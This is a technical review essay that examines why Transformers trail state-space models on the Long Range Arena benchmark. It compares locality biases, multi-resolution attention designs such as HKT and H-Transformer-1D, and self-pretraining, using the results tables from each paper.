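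ALiBi also lowers scores with distance, but it subtracts where LaS multiplies, and the difference is larger than it looks. Suppose a token compares just two others. One is next to it and has a score of 1; the other is far away and has a score of 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$ for LaS and a slope of 0.1 for ALiBi, the distant token gets these weights:

| Method | 50 places away | 500 places away |
|---|---|---|
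| Standard attention | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Multiplying (LaS, before pooling) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Subtracting (ALiBi) | 0.05 | practically 0 |

At 50 places, ALiBi lowers the distant token's score from 3 to −2, and at 500 places to −47. LaS lowers it to 0.02 at 50 places and to practically 0 at 500 and beyond. Because $e^0 = 1$, a token with a score of 0 still receives a positive weight, so under LaS the distant token can lose its advantage but still receives some attention.

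Multiplying scores by a decay factor can also raise the weight of irrelevant distant tokens. If the distant token is irrelevant and has a score of −3, standard attention gives it a weight of 0.02. Multiplication moves that score up to 0, and the weight rises to 0.28. A head with strong decay therefore gives all distant tokens about the same weight, and a thousand of them with a score of 0 together outweigh the one nearby token by about 400 to 1. The head can still distinguish between nearby tokens, but it does not necessarily prefer them to distant ones.

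It is unclear how strong the decay was in the experiments. Zimerman and Wolf place $\alpha$ between 0 and a bound, which they set to 0.0001 for Text and 0.001 for the other tasks, but they also write that $e^{-\alpha}$ lies in that range. These can't both be true, and neither fits what one would expect from the word "local". If $\alpha$ is at most 0.001, the decay is very mild, and a token 100 places away keeps at least 90% of its score. If $e^{-\alpha}$ is at most 0.001, even the adjacent token loses at least 99.9% of its score, and every head with a decay comes close to averaging over the whole past.

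Pooling is easier to interpret. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and its neighbours have 0.05 each, pooling over three tokens gives all three a weight of about 0.3 (if the next tokens out also have 0.05). No token can end up with more than a third of the weight, or a fifth when the window has five tokens. Except at the ends of the sequence, the result is the same as averaging each value with its neighbours first and then applying ordinary attention:

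$$\sum_j \frac{\alpha_{i,j-1}+\alpha_{i,j}+\alpha_{i,j+1}}{3}\,v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\frac{v_{j-1}+v_j+v_{j+1}}{3}$$

(Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is an attention weight, as in the original formula, not a decay rate.) Smoothing is thus a small fixed convolution on the values. It groups adjacent tokens anywhere in the sequence, without favoring either nearby or distant groups.

### What LaS attention scored

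LaS attention averaged 73.99% over five tasks, against 54.39% for the vanilla Transformer of 2020. The comparison flatters it, since 54.39% includes the old Retrieval score. Ma and colleagues reran the vanilla Transformer and got 59.24%, which reduces the gap from about 20 points to 15:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Transformer, rerun | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
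| LaS attention | 53.05 | 79.28 | 85.56 | 70.44 | 81.62 | 73.99 |
| LaS attention in blocks of 128 | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 54.61 | 65.73 |

Fifteen points is still a lot, and the 53.05% on ListOps is well outside the narrow range where the vanilla Transformer has always scored. But the training differed too. Zimerman and Wolf started from the S4 project's settings for each task and tuned the learning rate, the bound on $\alpha$ and the pooling window, but they took the vanilla Transformer's scores from earlier papers. Without a plain Transformer trained in the same way, we can't tell how many of the 15 points come from the new attention. LaS attention also remains 10 points behind the later S4 on these five tasks, and Zimerman and Wolf give no score for Path-X.

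A second experiment, on four tasks, shows the separate effects of decay and smoothing. To save computation, Zimerman and Wolf cut the sequences into blocks of 128 tokens and let each token attend only within its block. They left out Pathfinder, where the block version barely beats guessing.

| Attention in blocks of 128 | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 39.94 | 66.10 | 77.61 | 42.24 | 56.47 |
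| Decay alone | 41.08 | 70.65 | 81.42 | 59.48 | 63.16 |
| Smoothing alone | 46.13 | 75.86 | 80.64 | 61.38 | 66.00 |
| Smoothing and ALiBi | 40.61 | 66.35 | 81.02 | 51.68 | 59.92 |
| Smoothing and decay (LaS) | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 68.52 |

Smoothing helped more than locality. Adding smoothing to decay raised the average by 5.4 points, while adding decay to smoothing raised it by 2.5. The paper's text attributes the per-task differences to the wrong component, but the table is clear. On ListOps, the task at the centre of Cirrincione's complaint, adding decay to smoothing gave a negligible gain of 0.08 points.

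ALiBi's results are stronger evidence against the view. ALiBi is the most direct preference for nearby tokens in the table, and adding it to smoothing lowered the average by six points, including about five points on ListOps and nearly ten on both Text and Image. If attention needed only a preference for nearby tokens, ALiBi should have helped.

The results don't include plain attention in blocks of 128, without decay or smoothing, so the seven-point lead of decay over ALiBi could mean that decay helps, that ALiBi hurts, or both. The missing comparison matters because of the confusion over $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is at most 0.001, decay shrinks no score within a block of 128 by more than about 12%, and the model with decay alone is nearly plain attention.

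Zimerman and Wolf also looked for tasks on which their method should fail. In one, called Select, the model must pick out elements of a sequence, which requires attention to single tokens at arbitrary distances. LaS attention scored 0.783 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and standard attention scored 0.971. Pooling caps the weight of any one token, so a lower score for LaS attention was almost inevitable.

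In language modelling, the result depended on the size of the data. On two small character-level collections, Text8 and Enwik8, LaS attention predicted the next character slightly better than standard attention (1.333 bits per character against 1.356 on Text8). On the larger WikiText-103, with a bigger model, it did worse. The measure there is perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Attention | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
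|---|---|
| Standard | 20.20 |
| Decay alone | 20.34 |
| Smoothing alone | 21.69 |
| Smoothing and decay | 21.87 |

The component that helped most on the benchmark hurt performance the most on this collection, roughly as the trade-off between bias and data predicts. A learned bias may avoid this trade-off. Ma and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.07 on the same collection for MEGA, which learns its rates of decay, compared with 18.66 for a Transformer of similar size.

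### How a preference for near tokens could help with distant ones

Zimerman and Wolf propose that successful models build long dependencies out of short ones, layer by layer. This would explain why favouring short distances helps a model handle long ones, which they acknowledge seems odd. Attention can compare any two tokens directly, but many long dependencies involve more than two tokens.

In ListOps, for example, the outermost operator acts on the results of the inner lists, and comparing raw tokens does not produce those results. A model that first uses nearby tokens to reduce each inner list to its value leaves a much shorter problem for the next layer. If each layer multiplied the number of tokens that a position summarises by about 3.5, six layers (the depth of their ListOps model) would cover 2,000 tokens. Different decay rates in different heads are supposed to help because they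 let one layer combine information over several ranges.

S4's kernels for Path-X fit this account well, since they are narrow in the first layer and as wide as the picture in the last, but its kernels for Image do not. Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, studied a simplified S4 on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 and found that its kernels picked out a pixel's immediate neighbours in the picture. Accuracy stayed the same when they cut the kernels to 32 weights, one row of the image. It fell only slightly when they replaced every sequence layer after the first with one that passes its input through unchanged, so the model had used short dependencies without building long ones from them.

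Zimerman and Wolf plotted the attention weights of models trained on WikiText-103 and found that standard attention concentrated on nearby tokens, while LaS attention extended further, especially in the upper layers. They take this as a sign that LaS attention captures longer dependencies. However, multiplying the scores produces this pattern anyway, because distant tokens always keep some weight. The LaS model also made worse predictions than the standard model on this dataset.

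### A possible cost at the longest ranges

A strong local bias might also do harm at the longest distances. In *WaveSSM*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026) suspect this based on their own SSM, which stores the past differently from S4. Each number in S4's state mixes information from the entire history, whereas each number in WaveSSM's state records mainly one stretch of the past, because the model uses wavelets, short waves that are close to zero outside a limited stretch of time.

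Solozabal and colleagues tested eight versions on the benchmark. The best of them beat S4 by one to three points on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image. On Pathfinder, two versions matched S4 at about 94%, three scored between 62% and 74%, and three learned nothing. All eight failed on Path-X, where S4 reaches 96.35%. The researchers suggest a trade-off between strong locality and handling the very long dependencies in the hardest tasks.

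The pattern fits this view, but work by the same group suggests another explanation. Some variants of S4 had also failed on Path-X, and Solozabal and colleagues (2025) traced this to the step size, which controls how fast the kernel decays and oscillates. With a better step size, one of these variants scored 96.02%. WaveSSM's failure could have a similar cause.

WaveSSM also uses "local" in a different sense. Its state keeps separate stretches of the past apart, but an early stretch can count as much as a recent one, so it is a poor test of whether favouring recent tokens does harm. MEGA is a better test because its moving average does favour recent tokens, and it scores 97.98% on Path-X. But MEGA also has attention to carry information further. When Ma and colleagues confined that attention to blocks of 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the sequence, the score fell to 93.81%.

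## The view that attention should work at several resolutions

In Zimerman and Wolf's experiments, averaging over neighbouring tokens helped more than weakening the scores of distant ones. This is consistent with the other half of Cirrincione's criticism, the "single-scale bias". On this view, attention should compare single tokens and also larger units, such as pairs of tokens, blocks, or summaries of a whole passage.

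Researchers have built models along these lines since at least 2019 and called them "multi-scale" or "hierarchical". The labels cover quite different designs, some of which work at only one resolution.

### Heads that reach different distances

Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Scale Self-Attention for Text Classification*, attributed the Transformer's poor results on small datasets to a missing inductive bias. They changed only the attention window, giving each head its own. Some heads cover a token and its immediate neighbours, while others cover an eighth or a quarter of the sentence. Every head still compares single tokens, so the model combines several locality biases but works at only one resolution.

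They first tried the idea on an artificial task, mirrored summation. The input is a sequence of 100 random vectors, and the model must compute

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i \odot a_{101-i}$$

that is, multiply the first vector by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on for $K$ pairs, then add up the results. With 200,000 training sequences, the standard Transformer did best and the model with mixed windows came second. Models with only narrow windows did worse, and six layers were hardly better than two. Guo and colleagues concluded that stacking narrow windows is a poor way to capture long ranges. But six layers of these windows carry information at most 18 positions, and the outermost pair is 99 positions apart, so the narrow models had little chance. The more telling result is the standard Transformer's. With plenty of data and a task about long distances, having no structural prior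 did it no harm.

On real text the mixed windows won. Over 16 small collections of reviews, most of them about products, with 1,400 training examples each, they averaged 86.34% against 82.78% for the standard Transformer. On SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, Guo and colleagues also varied the windows:

| Model on SNLI | Accuracy (%) |
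|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 82.2 |
| Every head covers a quarter of the sentence | 80.7 |
| Every head has a narrow window | 84.3 |
| Mixed windows, same mix in every layer | 84.9 |
| Mixed windows, more narrow ones in lower layers | 85.9 |
| Mixed windows, more wide ones in lower layers | 84.3 |

More than half of the 3.7-point gain over the standard Transformer on SNLI comes with a single narrow window. Mixing window sizes adds another 1.6 points, but only if the heads with narrow windows are mostly in the lower layers. If they are mostly in the upper layers, the mixture does no better than one narrow window everywhere. The gain with a single window is hard to interpret because the new model also drops the feed-forward network, and Guo and colleagues chose the standard Transformer's settings by rule of thumb. SNLI's inputs are single sentences, so these results don't concern long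 sequences.

Guo and colleagues also examined BERT, a standard Transformer pretrained on a large body of text. In its first layer, one head attended only to nearby tokens while another covered all distances about equally. Lower layers attended mostly to nearby tokens, and deeper layers gradually reached further. With enough data, standard attention had learned roughly the arrangement that Guo and colleagues built in by hand. *Lite Transformer with Long-Short Range Attention* (2020) similarly assigns some heads to local context and others to distant relationships, and reports consistent gains on several language tasks.

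### Summaries beside single tokens

*Long-Short Transformer* goes a step further and adds a second resolution. For each head, the model computes a small number $r$ of summaries of the whole sequence:

$$P = \text{softmax}(XW^P), \qquad \bar{K} = P^\top K, \qquad \bar{V} = P^\top V$$

$X$ holds the token vectors, and $P$ has one row per token and one column per summary. The weights in each column depend on the tokens' content and add up to 1, so each summary is a weighted average of all tokens. Every token then attends to its neighbours and to the summaries in a single softmax. The paper's standard setting uses 16 neighbours and 32 summaries, so each token makes 48 comparisons however long the sequence is.

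Averaging tends to shrink vectors, so the summaries started out with weaker scores than the single tokens. The model made little use of the summaries until the researchers normalised the two groups separately.

This design favours nearby tokens, although it has no explicit penalty for distance. If all 48 scores are equal, the 16 neighbours receive a third of the weight directly, plus whatever they receive through the summaries. In standard attention over a 1,296-character review, also with equal scores, they would receive about 1.2%.

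The combination helped only a little on the benchmark's three text-based tasks. Standard attention averaged 61.59%, while the new model averaged 61.77% in the standard setting and 62.90% with the best setting for each task. The summaries without the window reached 61.98%. According to the paper's text, combining the two helps most on ListOps, but in its table the window adds 0.6 points on ListOps and 2.1 on Text. The best ListOps score, 38.36%, is about a point above standard attention and far below S4's 59.60%. If Transformers were stuck at 37% on this task because they lacked a second resolution, one would expect a larger gain from adding it.

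Zeng and colleagues let the content decide where the model needs a fine resolution. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, their method (MRA) works like this:

1. It cuts the sequence into 32 blocks of 32 tokens and averages the queries and keys in each.
2. It compares every block with every other, which takes 1,024 scores instead of about a million.
3. It picks the pairs of blocks with the highest scores and computes all 1,024 token-to-token scores within each of these pairs.
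4. In the remaining pairs, every token-to-token score takes the value for the whole block.

Resolution depends on content rather than distance, so two passages at opposite ends of a document can get an exact comparison if they match well, while two adjacent passages may get only a rough one.

MRA is meant to approximate standard attention with less computation, and as expected it scored about the same on the benchmark, 59.0% against 58.7%. Surprisingly, a variant that uses the coarse scores to choose the blocks and then discards them reached 59.4%. The coarse resolution helped find the relevant tokens, but keeping it in the attention itself brought no benefit. Zeng and colleagues think that ignoring most token pairs reduces overfitting when data are scarce.

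They tested this explanation on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, and added altered copies of those images. The benchmark's Image task uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Attention | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| MRA | 39.5 | 48.9 |
| MRA without coarse scores | 41.1 | 49.2 |
| Longformer | 42.6 | 49.1 |

Standard attention trailed Longformer by 4.1 points on the small dataset and by 0.4 on the large one. Longformer also improved on CIFAR-10, from 39.52% to 42.71%, as its window shrank from 256 tokens to 64. Zeng and colleagues infer that standard attention needs more data to make up for its missing locality bias, and they advise caution in interpreting the benchmark's scores. The result would be expected if a prior mainly reduces the amount of data a model needs, though the two datasets differ in more than size.

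### How the Hierarchical Kernel Transformer works

Cirrincione's own model, the Hierarchical Kernel Transformer (HKT), scores the whole sequence at each resolution and adds up the results. The main version has three levels.

1. **Downsampling.** A trainable convolution moves along the sequence in steps of two and combines each position where it stops with the two positions before it. This gives a sequence half as long. A second convolution halves it again, so 1,024 tokens become sequences of 1,024, 512 and 256 vectors.
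2. **Scores.** Each level $l$ has its own query and key matrices and computes a full table of scores $S^{(l)}$ between its vectors.
3. **Upsampling and mixing.** The model copies each coarse score to all the token pairs it stands for, then takes a weighted sum over the levels:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{l=0}^{2} \lambda_l\, S^{(l)}_{\lfloor i/2^l \rfloor,\ \lfloor j/2^l \rfloor}$$

4. **Softmax and convolution.** The softmax turns these sums into attention weights. Each head then blends the attention output with that of an ordinary convolution, in proportions that it learns.
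5. **Fusion.** A small network computes, from the average of all tokens, how much each level's output should count.

The weights $\lambda_l$ are also learned, and add up to 1. The notation $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. With tokens numbered from 0, the score of tokens 100 and 900 is a mixture of three scores: the one for the tokens themselves, the one for pairs 50 and 450, and the one for blocks 25 and 225. (The published formula for the fourth step doesn't quite work as written, since it multiplies a table of weights for 1,024 tokens by a sequence of 512 or 256 vectors. The program must stretch the shorter sequences somewhere.)

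At the coarsest level, each block stands for only four tokens. Cirrincione calls this level "global", but it divides a sequence of 1,024 tokens into 256 blocks. Reaching a block that covers half the sequence would take seven more levels.

The blocks are also slightly misaligned with their tokens. Block 25 represents tokens 100 to 103, but the convolutions compute it from tokens 94 to 100, so three of its four tokens contribute nothing to it. This misalignment prevents information from leaking backwards from later tokens, which is necessary for generating text but not for the paper's classification tasks.

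HKT's coarse levels treat all distances alike. They compare block 25 with block 26 and with block 225 by the same formula and with the same $\lambda$. If all scores are equal, every token gets the same weight, as in standard attention. If the blocks did not overlap, moving a whole block to the other end of the sequence would leave its scores with the other blocks unchanged. The coarse levels add grouping, so all 16 token pairs between two blocks share part of their score, wherever the blocks are. This resembles the smoothing in Zimerman and Wolf's model.

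Cirrincione does claim one built-in preference, that two tokens in the same block get the highest possible score at that level. Even if this were true, it would cover a distance of at most three tokens. The proof also requires the score matrices to have no negative eigenvalues, and in his trained model about half of the eigenvalues were negative. Meeting that condition still wouldn't guarantee the claim, because if a block's vector has a positive score with itself, it has twice that score with a vector that points the same way and is twice as long.

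The convolution branch provides a locality bias, but it is a separate component that one could add to standard attention without any hierarchy.

### The cost

The bound on the extra computation follows from counting scores. Level $l$ has $n/2^l$ vectors and therefore $n^2/4^l$ scores. For $L$ levels the total, relative to the $n^2$ scores of standard attention, is

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac1{16} + \dots + \frac1{4^{L-1}} = \frac{1-4^{-L}}{1-\frac14} = \frac43\left(1-4^{-L}\right)$$

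For three levels this gives $1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125$. However many levels there are, the total stays below 4/3.

The count leaves out the convolutions, the upsampling and the mixing. A training step took 1.46 times as long with 1,024 tokens (30.3 milliseconds instead of 20.8) and 2.3 times as long with 128 tokens. Prediction with 1,024 tokens took 1.67 times as long.

Memory use grew more, by a factor of 3.1 (from 552 to 1,729 megabytes), although the paper's text gives a factor of about 2. Storing every level's scores at full size after upsampling would explain a factor of roughly 3, since the program would then hold three tables of $n^2$ entries instead of one. Memory often limits how long a sequence a Transformer can process, so this increase matters more than the 31% in the abstract.

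### The theory

Much of the paper is mathematical, but little of the mathematics bears on why HKT should learn better. Cirrincione shows that HKT can reproduce standard attention by giving the coarse levels and the convolution no weight, so it is at least as expressive. But Zimerman and Wolf had already argued that Transformers aren't limited by a lack of expressiveness.

He also derives an estimate of how much each extra level reduces the error. The reduction is proportional to

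$$\sigma^2\left(\rho_l^2 - \rho_{l-1}^2\right) - (\kappa_l - 1)\,\rho_l^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target, $\rho_l^2$ is the share of that variance which the scores at level $l$ explain, and $\kappa_l$ measures departure from a normal distribution, for which it equals 1. In a trained model he measured a $\kappa_l$ of about 33. The second term is then about $32\rho_l^2$. If the target is a digit from 0 to 9, as in ListOps, its variance can't exceed 20.25, so the first term is at most $20.25\rho_l^2$ and the estimate is negative at every level. Cirrincione's own rule is that such a level should get a weight of zero. With the measured values, his theory recommends switching off the hierarchy that his experiments favour.

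He also shows that the error shrinks geometrically as levels are added, provided that each level removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. He assumes this condition and doesn't prove it. In his test, accuracy fell slightly when he went from two levels to three.

### The gains over a retrained baseline

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Cirrincione trained a standard Transformer of the same depth and width on the same data as HKT, which many papers in this field fail to do, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds. The figures are validation accuracies in per cent:

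| Task | Length | Standard attention | HKT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ListOps | 512 | 50.33 ± 0.12 | 55.10 ± 0.29 | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 34.01 ± 0.19 | 35.45 ± 0.09 | 1.44 |
| Film reviews, character by character | 1,024 | 62.72 ± 0.40 | 70.19 ± 0.57 | 7.47 |

All three gains are much larger than the variation between seeds, but that variation does not include the error from the choice of validation examples. The ListOps validation set has only 1,000 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper gives no test accuracy for ListOps, and for the reviews it gives only HKT's, which is 67.98%. On the images, test accuracy is 35.30% for HKT and 33.97% for the baseline, which agrees with the validation results.

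Cirrincione did not test HKT on the Long Range Arena itself. He generated his own ListOps expressions, with a nesting depth of 3 and at most five arguments per operator. If depth 3 means three operators deep, the longest possible expression has 31 lists and 125 digits, or 187 tokens, and padding fills the rest of the 512 positions. The original expressions are far longer on average. He kept only the last 1,024 characters of each review. He acknowledges that he did not use the original ListOps data, and leaves the full benchmark, including Pathfinder, to future work. The 36.37% score he cites first against standard attention comes from the original ListOps task, on which nobody has yet reported a score for HKT.

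The image baseline is also weak, scoring 34.01% compared with 42.44% for the vanilla Transformer of 2020. Cirrincione attributes the gap to a smaller model and less training. The 1.4-point gain over this baseline might disappear with longer training.

The paper mentions no positional encoding for either model. If neither has one, unmasked standard attention cannot take word order into account, whereas HKT gets information about order from its convolutions. Some of the gain would then come simply from having that information, which a positional encoding might supply just as well.

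### Does the hierarchy explain the gains?

Cirrincione attributes almost all of the ListOps gain to the hierarchy, on the strength of tests in which he removed one component at a time or changed the number of levels:

| Version of HKT on synthetic ListOps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model, three levels | 55.2 |
| One level, in the test of components | 36.8 |
| One level, in the test of level numbers | 49.9 |
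| Two levels | 55.7 |
| Three levels, in the test of level numbers | 55.3 |
| Four levels | 57.7 |
| Without the convolution branch | 52.1 |
| Without the attention branch | 43.7 |

The one-level model appears twice, with scores 13 points apart, though Cirrincione describes both versions as flat attention and both have the same width and 30 epochs of training. He attributes the lower score, which is well below standard attention's 50.33%, to the one-level HKT being a different architecture from a standard Transformer, but the same is true of the version that scored 49.9%. The hierarchy adds either 18 points or about 5, depending on which score is right, and only the smaller figure is consistent with the abstract's gain over standard attention.

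Removing the convolution branch lowers the score to 52.1%, about 1.8 points above standard attention. That gap is little more than the standard error from the validation set, and the remaining model still uses convolutions for downsampling. So most of the advantage depends on the convolution branch, which is not multi-resolution attention.

Convolution alone doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since the one-level models presumably keep their convolution branch, and even the better of the two scored no higher than standard attention. Perhaps the hierarchy and the convolution work together. A convolution over blocks of four tokens reaches four times as far as the same convolution over single tokens, so the hierarchy may help mainly by extending the convolution's reach. Adding convolutions of several widths to standard attention would test this, but Cirrincione did not try it.

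Nearly all of the gain comes from adding a second level, whose blocks each represent two tokens. A third level makes no difference, and a fourth adds two points, which is close to the noise. When blocks triple in size at each level instead of doubling, they reach 27 tokens at the fourth level, where the score is 54.8%, slightly lower than with two levels. If standard attention did badly because it lacks large units for long ranges, the larger blocks should have helped most, but they added little beyond grouping tokens in twos or threes.

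*MS-GLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in linear attention, a variant that needs less compute than standard attention. The model runs several branches at different resolutions. The combination of 1, 2 and 4 tokens, the same as in HKT, gave the best overall results in language modelling, recall and long contexts. A version with only the branches for 2 and 4 tokens did worse in every setting, so at least in this model, coarse units can supplement single tokens but can't replace them.

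Cirrincione also found that increasing HKT's width from 128 to 512 raised accuracy only from 55.2% to 55.6%. He concludes that the structure matters and not the model's capacity. His argument would be stronger if he had also widened the standard Transformer, because the result doesn't show whether standard attention had stopped benefiting from width too.

### Fine nearby, coarse far away

In *H-Transformer-1D*, Zhu and Soricut (2021) raised an objection that also applies to HKT, which came five years later: if a model computes attention over the whole sequence at several resolutions, the coarse levels add little information, because the finest level already contains everything. So they used each level for a different range of distances. Their model compares each token exactly with its neighbours, with pairs of tokens a little further away, with blocks of four beyond that, and so on.

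The idea comes from numerical physics, where programs calculate nearby interactions exactly and approximate distant ones. A 2018 study of language models gave a reason to try it on text. The models used about 200 tokens of context, but word order mattered only in the most recent 20.

In a sequence of 16 words, for example, the first word's comparisons are as follows:

| Words | Units | Comparisons |
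|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Single words | 4 |
| 5 to 8 | Pairs | 2 |
| 9 to 16 | Blocks of four | 2 |

The first word then needs 8 comparisons instead of 16. Each doubling of the sequence adds two more, so the first word in a sequence of 1,024 needs only 20. The queries become coarser too, so when the model compares the first word with a block of four, it uses the average query of words 1 to 4.

Unlike HKT, Zhu and Soricut's architecture treats near and distant tokens differently. It represents distant tokens less precisely, but does not necessarily give them less weight. It adds up the values in a block instead of averaging them, and counts all of the block's tokens when normalising the weights. If all scores are equal, each token therefore gets the same weight as in standard attention.

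Many other designs, including *Long-Short Transformer*, count each summary once, so a block of 16 distant tokens gets no more weight than a single nearby token with the same score. *CEDAR* (2026), which keeps every block visible as a summary and expands selected ones into exact tokens, corrects for this by adding the logarithm of the block's size to the summary's score. Since $e^{\log 16} = 16$, a summary of 16 tokens then counts 16 times. Without this term, summarizing distant tokens also biases attention toward nearby ones, which makes it harder to tell whether the difference in resolution or the locality bias helps.

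H-Transformer-1D did very well in its original tests and much worse when Zeng and colleagues ran it again:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Transformer-1D, Zhu and Soricut | 49.53 | 78.69 | 63.99 | 46.05 | 68.78 | 61.41 |
| H-Transformer-1D, Zeng and colleagues | 30.4 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 42.1 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| Standard attention, Zeng and colleagues | 37.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 | 38.5 | 72.8 | 58.7 |

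The original scores on ListOps and Text are 12 to 13 points above the best that standard attention has reached in the usual reruns. If they held up, they would be among the best evidence that resolution should depend on distance. When Zeng and colleagues reran the method, it did no better than standard attention on Text and worse on ListOps, where an error bar of 8.8 points suggests that some runs failed to learn. They used a third-party implementation, which may be at fault rather than the method.

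The results on language also conflict. Zhu and Soricut trained H-Transformer-1D models on the One Billion Word dataset and got a perplexity of 20.25, against 24.8 for a standard Transformer of the same size. That dataset consists of single sentences in random order, however, so this result is weak evidence about long-range performance. Zeng and colleagues trained small models to fill in missing words in 512-token passages, and H-Transformer-1D got 43.7% right, against 57.0% for standard attention. They suspect that the coarse treatment of distant text prevents the model from picking out a specific distant word.

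*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose design keeps this limitation in return for speed. The model attends exactly to nearby text and reaches earlier chunks only through a learned summary token at the end of each.

The clearest gains from this kind of attention come from images. *Atlas* (Agrawal, Lian and colleagues, 2025) cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token and builds coarser copies in which one token summarises a square of 16 finer ones. Each token attends to a window of 256 neighbours at its own resolution and to a window at every coarser one. Information also flows from fine tokens to coarse ones. Unlike in HKT, the number of levels grows with the size of the image, so the coarsest window always covers the whole image.

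In a test with small networks of four layers and images of 9,216 tokens, this attention reached 70.81%, standard attention 60.57%, and windows alone 41.65%. Here the comparison with standard attention is informative, because both models can reach the entire image and the standard one does so at full resolution. A second test, with 4,096 tokens, separated the components:

| Attention | Accuracy (%) |
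|---|---|
| Windows at one resolution | 59.39 |
| Windows at two resolutions, without exchange between them | 65.14 |
| Exchange from coarse to fine | 69.04 |
| Exchange from fine to coarse | 69.92 |
| Exchange in both directions | 72.02 |

The second resolution alone adds almost six points, but it also gives the model its only view of the whole image, so the gain could come from the longer reach rather than the coarser units.

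Atlas's ten-point lead over standard attention shrank to 0.38 points (91.04% against 90.66%) with full-size models and more than three times as many epochs of training. The full-size models differ from the small ones in several ways, including a set of convolutions at the start of Atlas, so longer training isn't the only possible reason. Agrawal and colleagues also made their large images by enlarging ordinary ones. The longer sequences therefore held no more detail than the originals, and a model could do well on them without combining fine detail across long distances.

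## The view that training explains the gap

Transformers may also do badly on the Long Range Arena because of their training. Pretrained Transformers summarise long texts, complete code and predict how proteins fold, all of which involve long-range dependencies, but the benchmark's models start from random weights and learn only from labels. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) argue that this practice grossly exaggerates the differences between architectures. They raised the vanilla Transformer's average from 53.66% to more than 81% almost entirely by changing how they trained it.

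### How self-pretraining works

Pretraining normally uses a large outside collection of text or images, so a higher score might only reflect the extra data. Amos and colleagues used self-pretraining, which needs nothing beyond the task's own training examples. It has two stages:

1. Pretraining. The model sees the training sequences without their labels and learns to predict tokens. In the masked version, it fills in hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the pixels in the image tasks, 15% of the characters in the text tasks and 10% of the tokens in ListOps. In the causal version, the model predicts each token from the ones before it.
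2. Fine-tuning. The model keeps its weights, gets a classifier in place of the layer that predicted tokens, and trains on the labels as usual.

Labels alone give a model little to learn from. The average film review in the Text task has 1,296 characters but only one label. Hiding 15% of the characters gives the model about 190 characters to predict as well.

### Scores at the original model size

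Amos and colleagues took the 2020 scores as their baseline, including the Retrieval score of 57.46% that later reruns raised by 20 points or more. Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, repeated the experiment on every task except Path-X. They used the same code and also trained the models from scratch, which gives a fairer baseline:

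| Task | From scratch, 2020 | From scratch, rerun | Masked self-pretraining | Causal self-pretraining | Masked self-pretraining, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 40.2 | 59.75 | 59.15 | 56 |
| Text | 64.27 | 65.3 | 89.27 | 88.81 | 89 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 77.6 | 88.64 | 90.38 | 88 |
| Image | 42.44 | 49.9 | 74.22 | 76.00 | 72 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 67 | 88.45 | 88.49 | 85 |
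| Path-X | chance | – | 87.73 | 88.05 | – |
| Average of the first five | 54.39 | 60.0 | 80.07 | 80.57 | 78.0 |
| Average of all six | 53.66 | – | 81.34 | 81.81 | – |

Measured against the rerun, self-pretraining adds 18 points instead of 26 over five tasks. This is still more than the 15-point gap between LaS attention and a retrained Transformer, and self-pretraining does not change the attention formula. The ListOps score, which had hardly moved in earlier reruns, rises to between 56% and 60%, about the level of S4.

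The set-up differs from that of Tay and colleagues (2020) in two small ways. The classifier averages the tokens, or takes their maximum or the last one, instead of using a special token, and the feed-forward networks for ListOps and Text are half as wide. Neither change seems likely to explain much, since the rerun from scratch used the same configuration. On Path-X, where the pooling method mattered most, no model beat chance without pretraining, whichever method it used.

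### Larger models with rotary encoding

Amos and colleagues then gave the Transformer rotary encoding, enlarged it for some tasks, and compared it with S4:

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 90.34 |
| Retrieval | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 88.74 |
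| Image | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 89.36 |
| Pathfinder | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 94.92 |
| Path-X | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| Average | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 86.93 |

(The paper prints 86.75 for the last average, but the six scores give 86.93.)

The self-pretrained Transformer and S4 score about the same, since a 0.12-point difference without error bars is not evidence that either is better. S4 still leads on Image and Path-X, while the Transformer leads on the three text-based tasks. S4 gains less than a point from self-pretraining.

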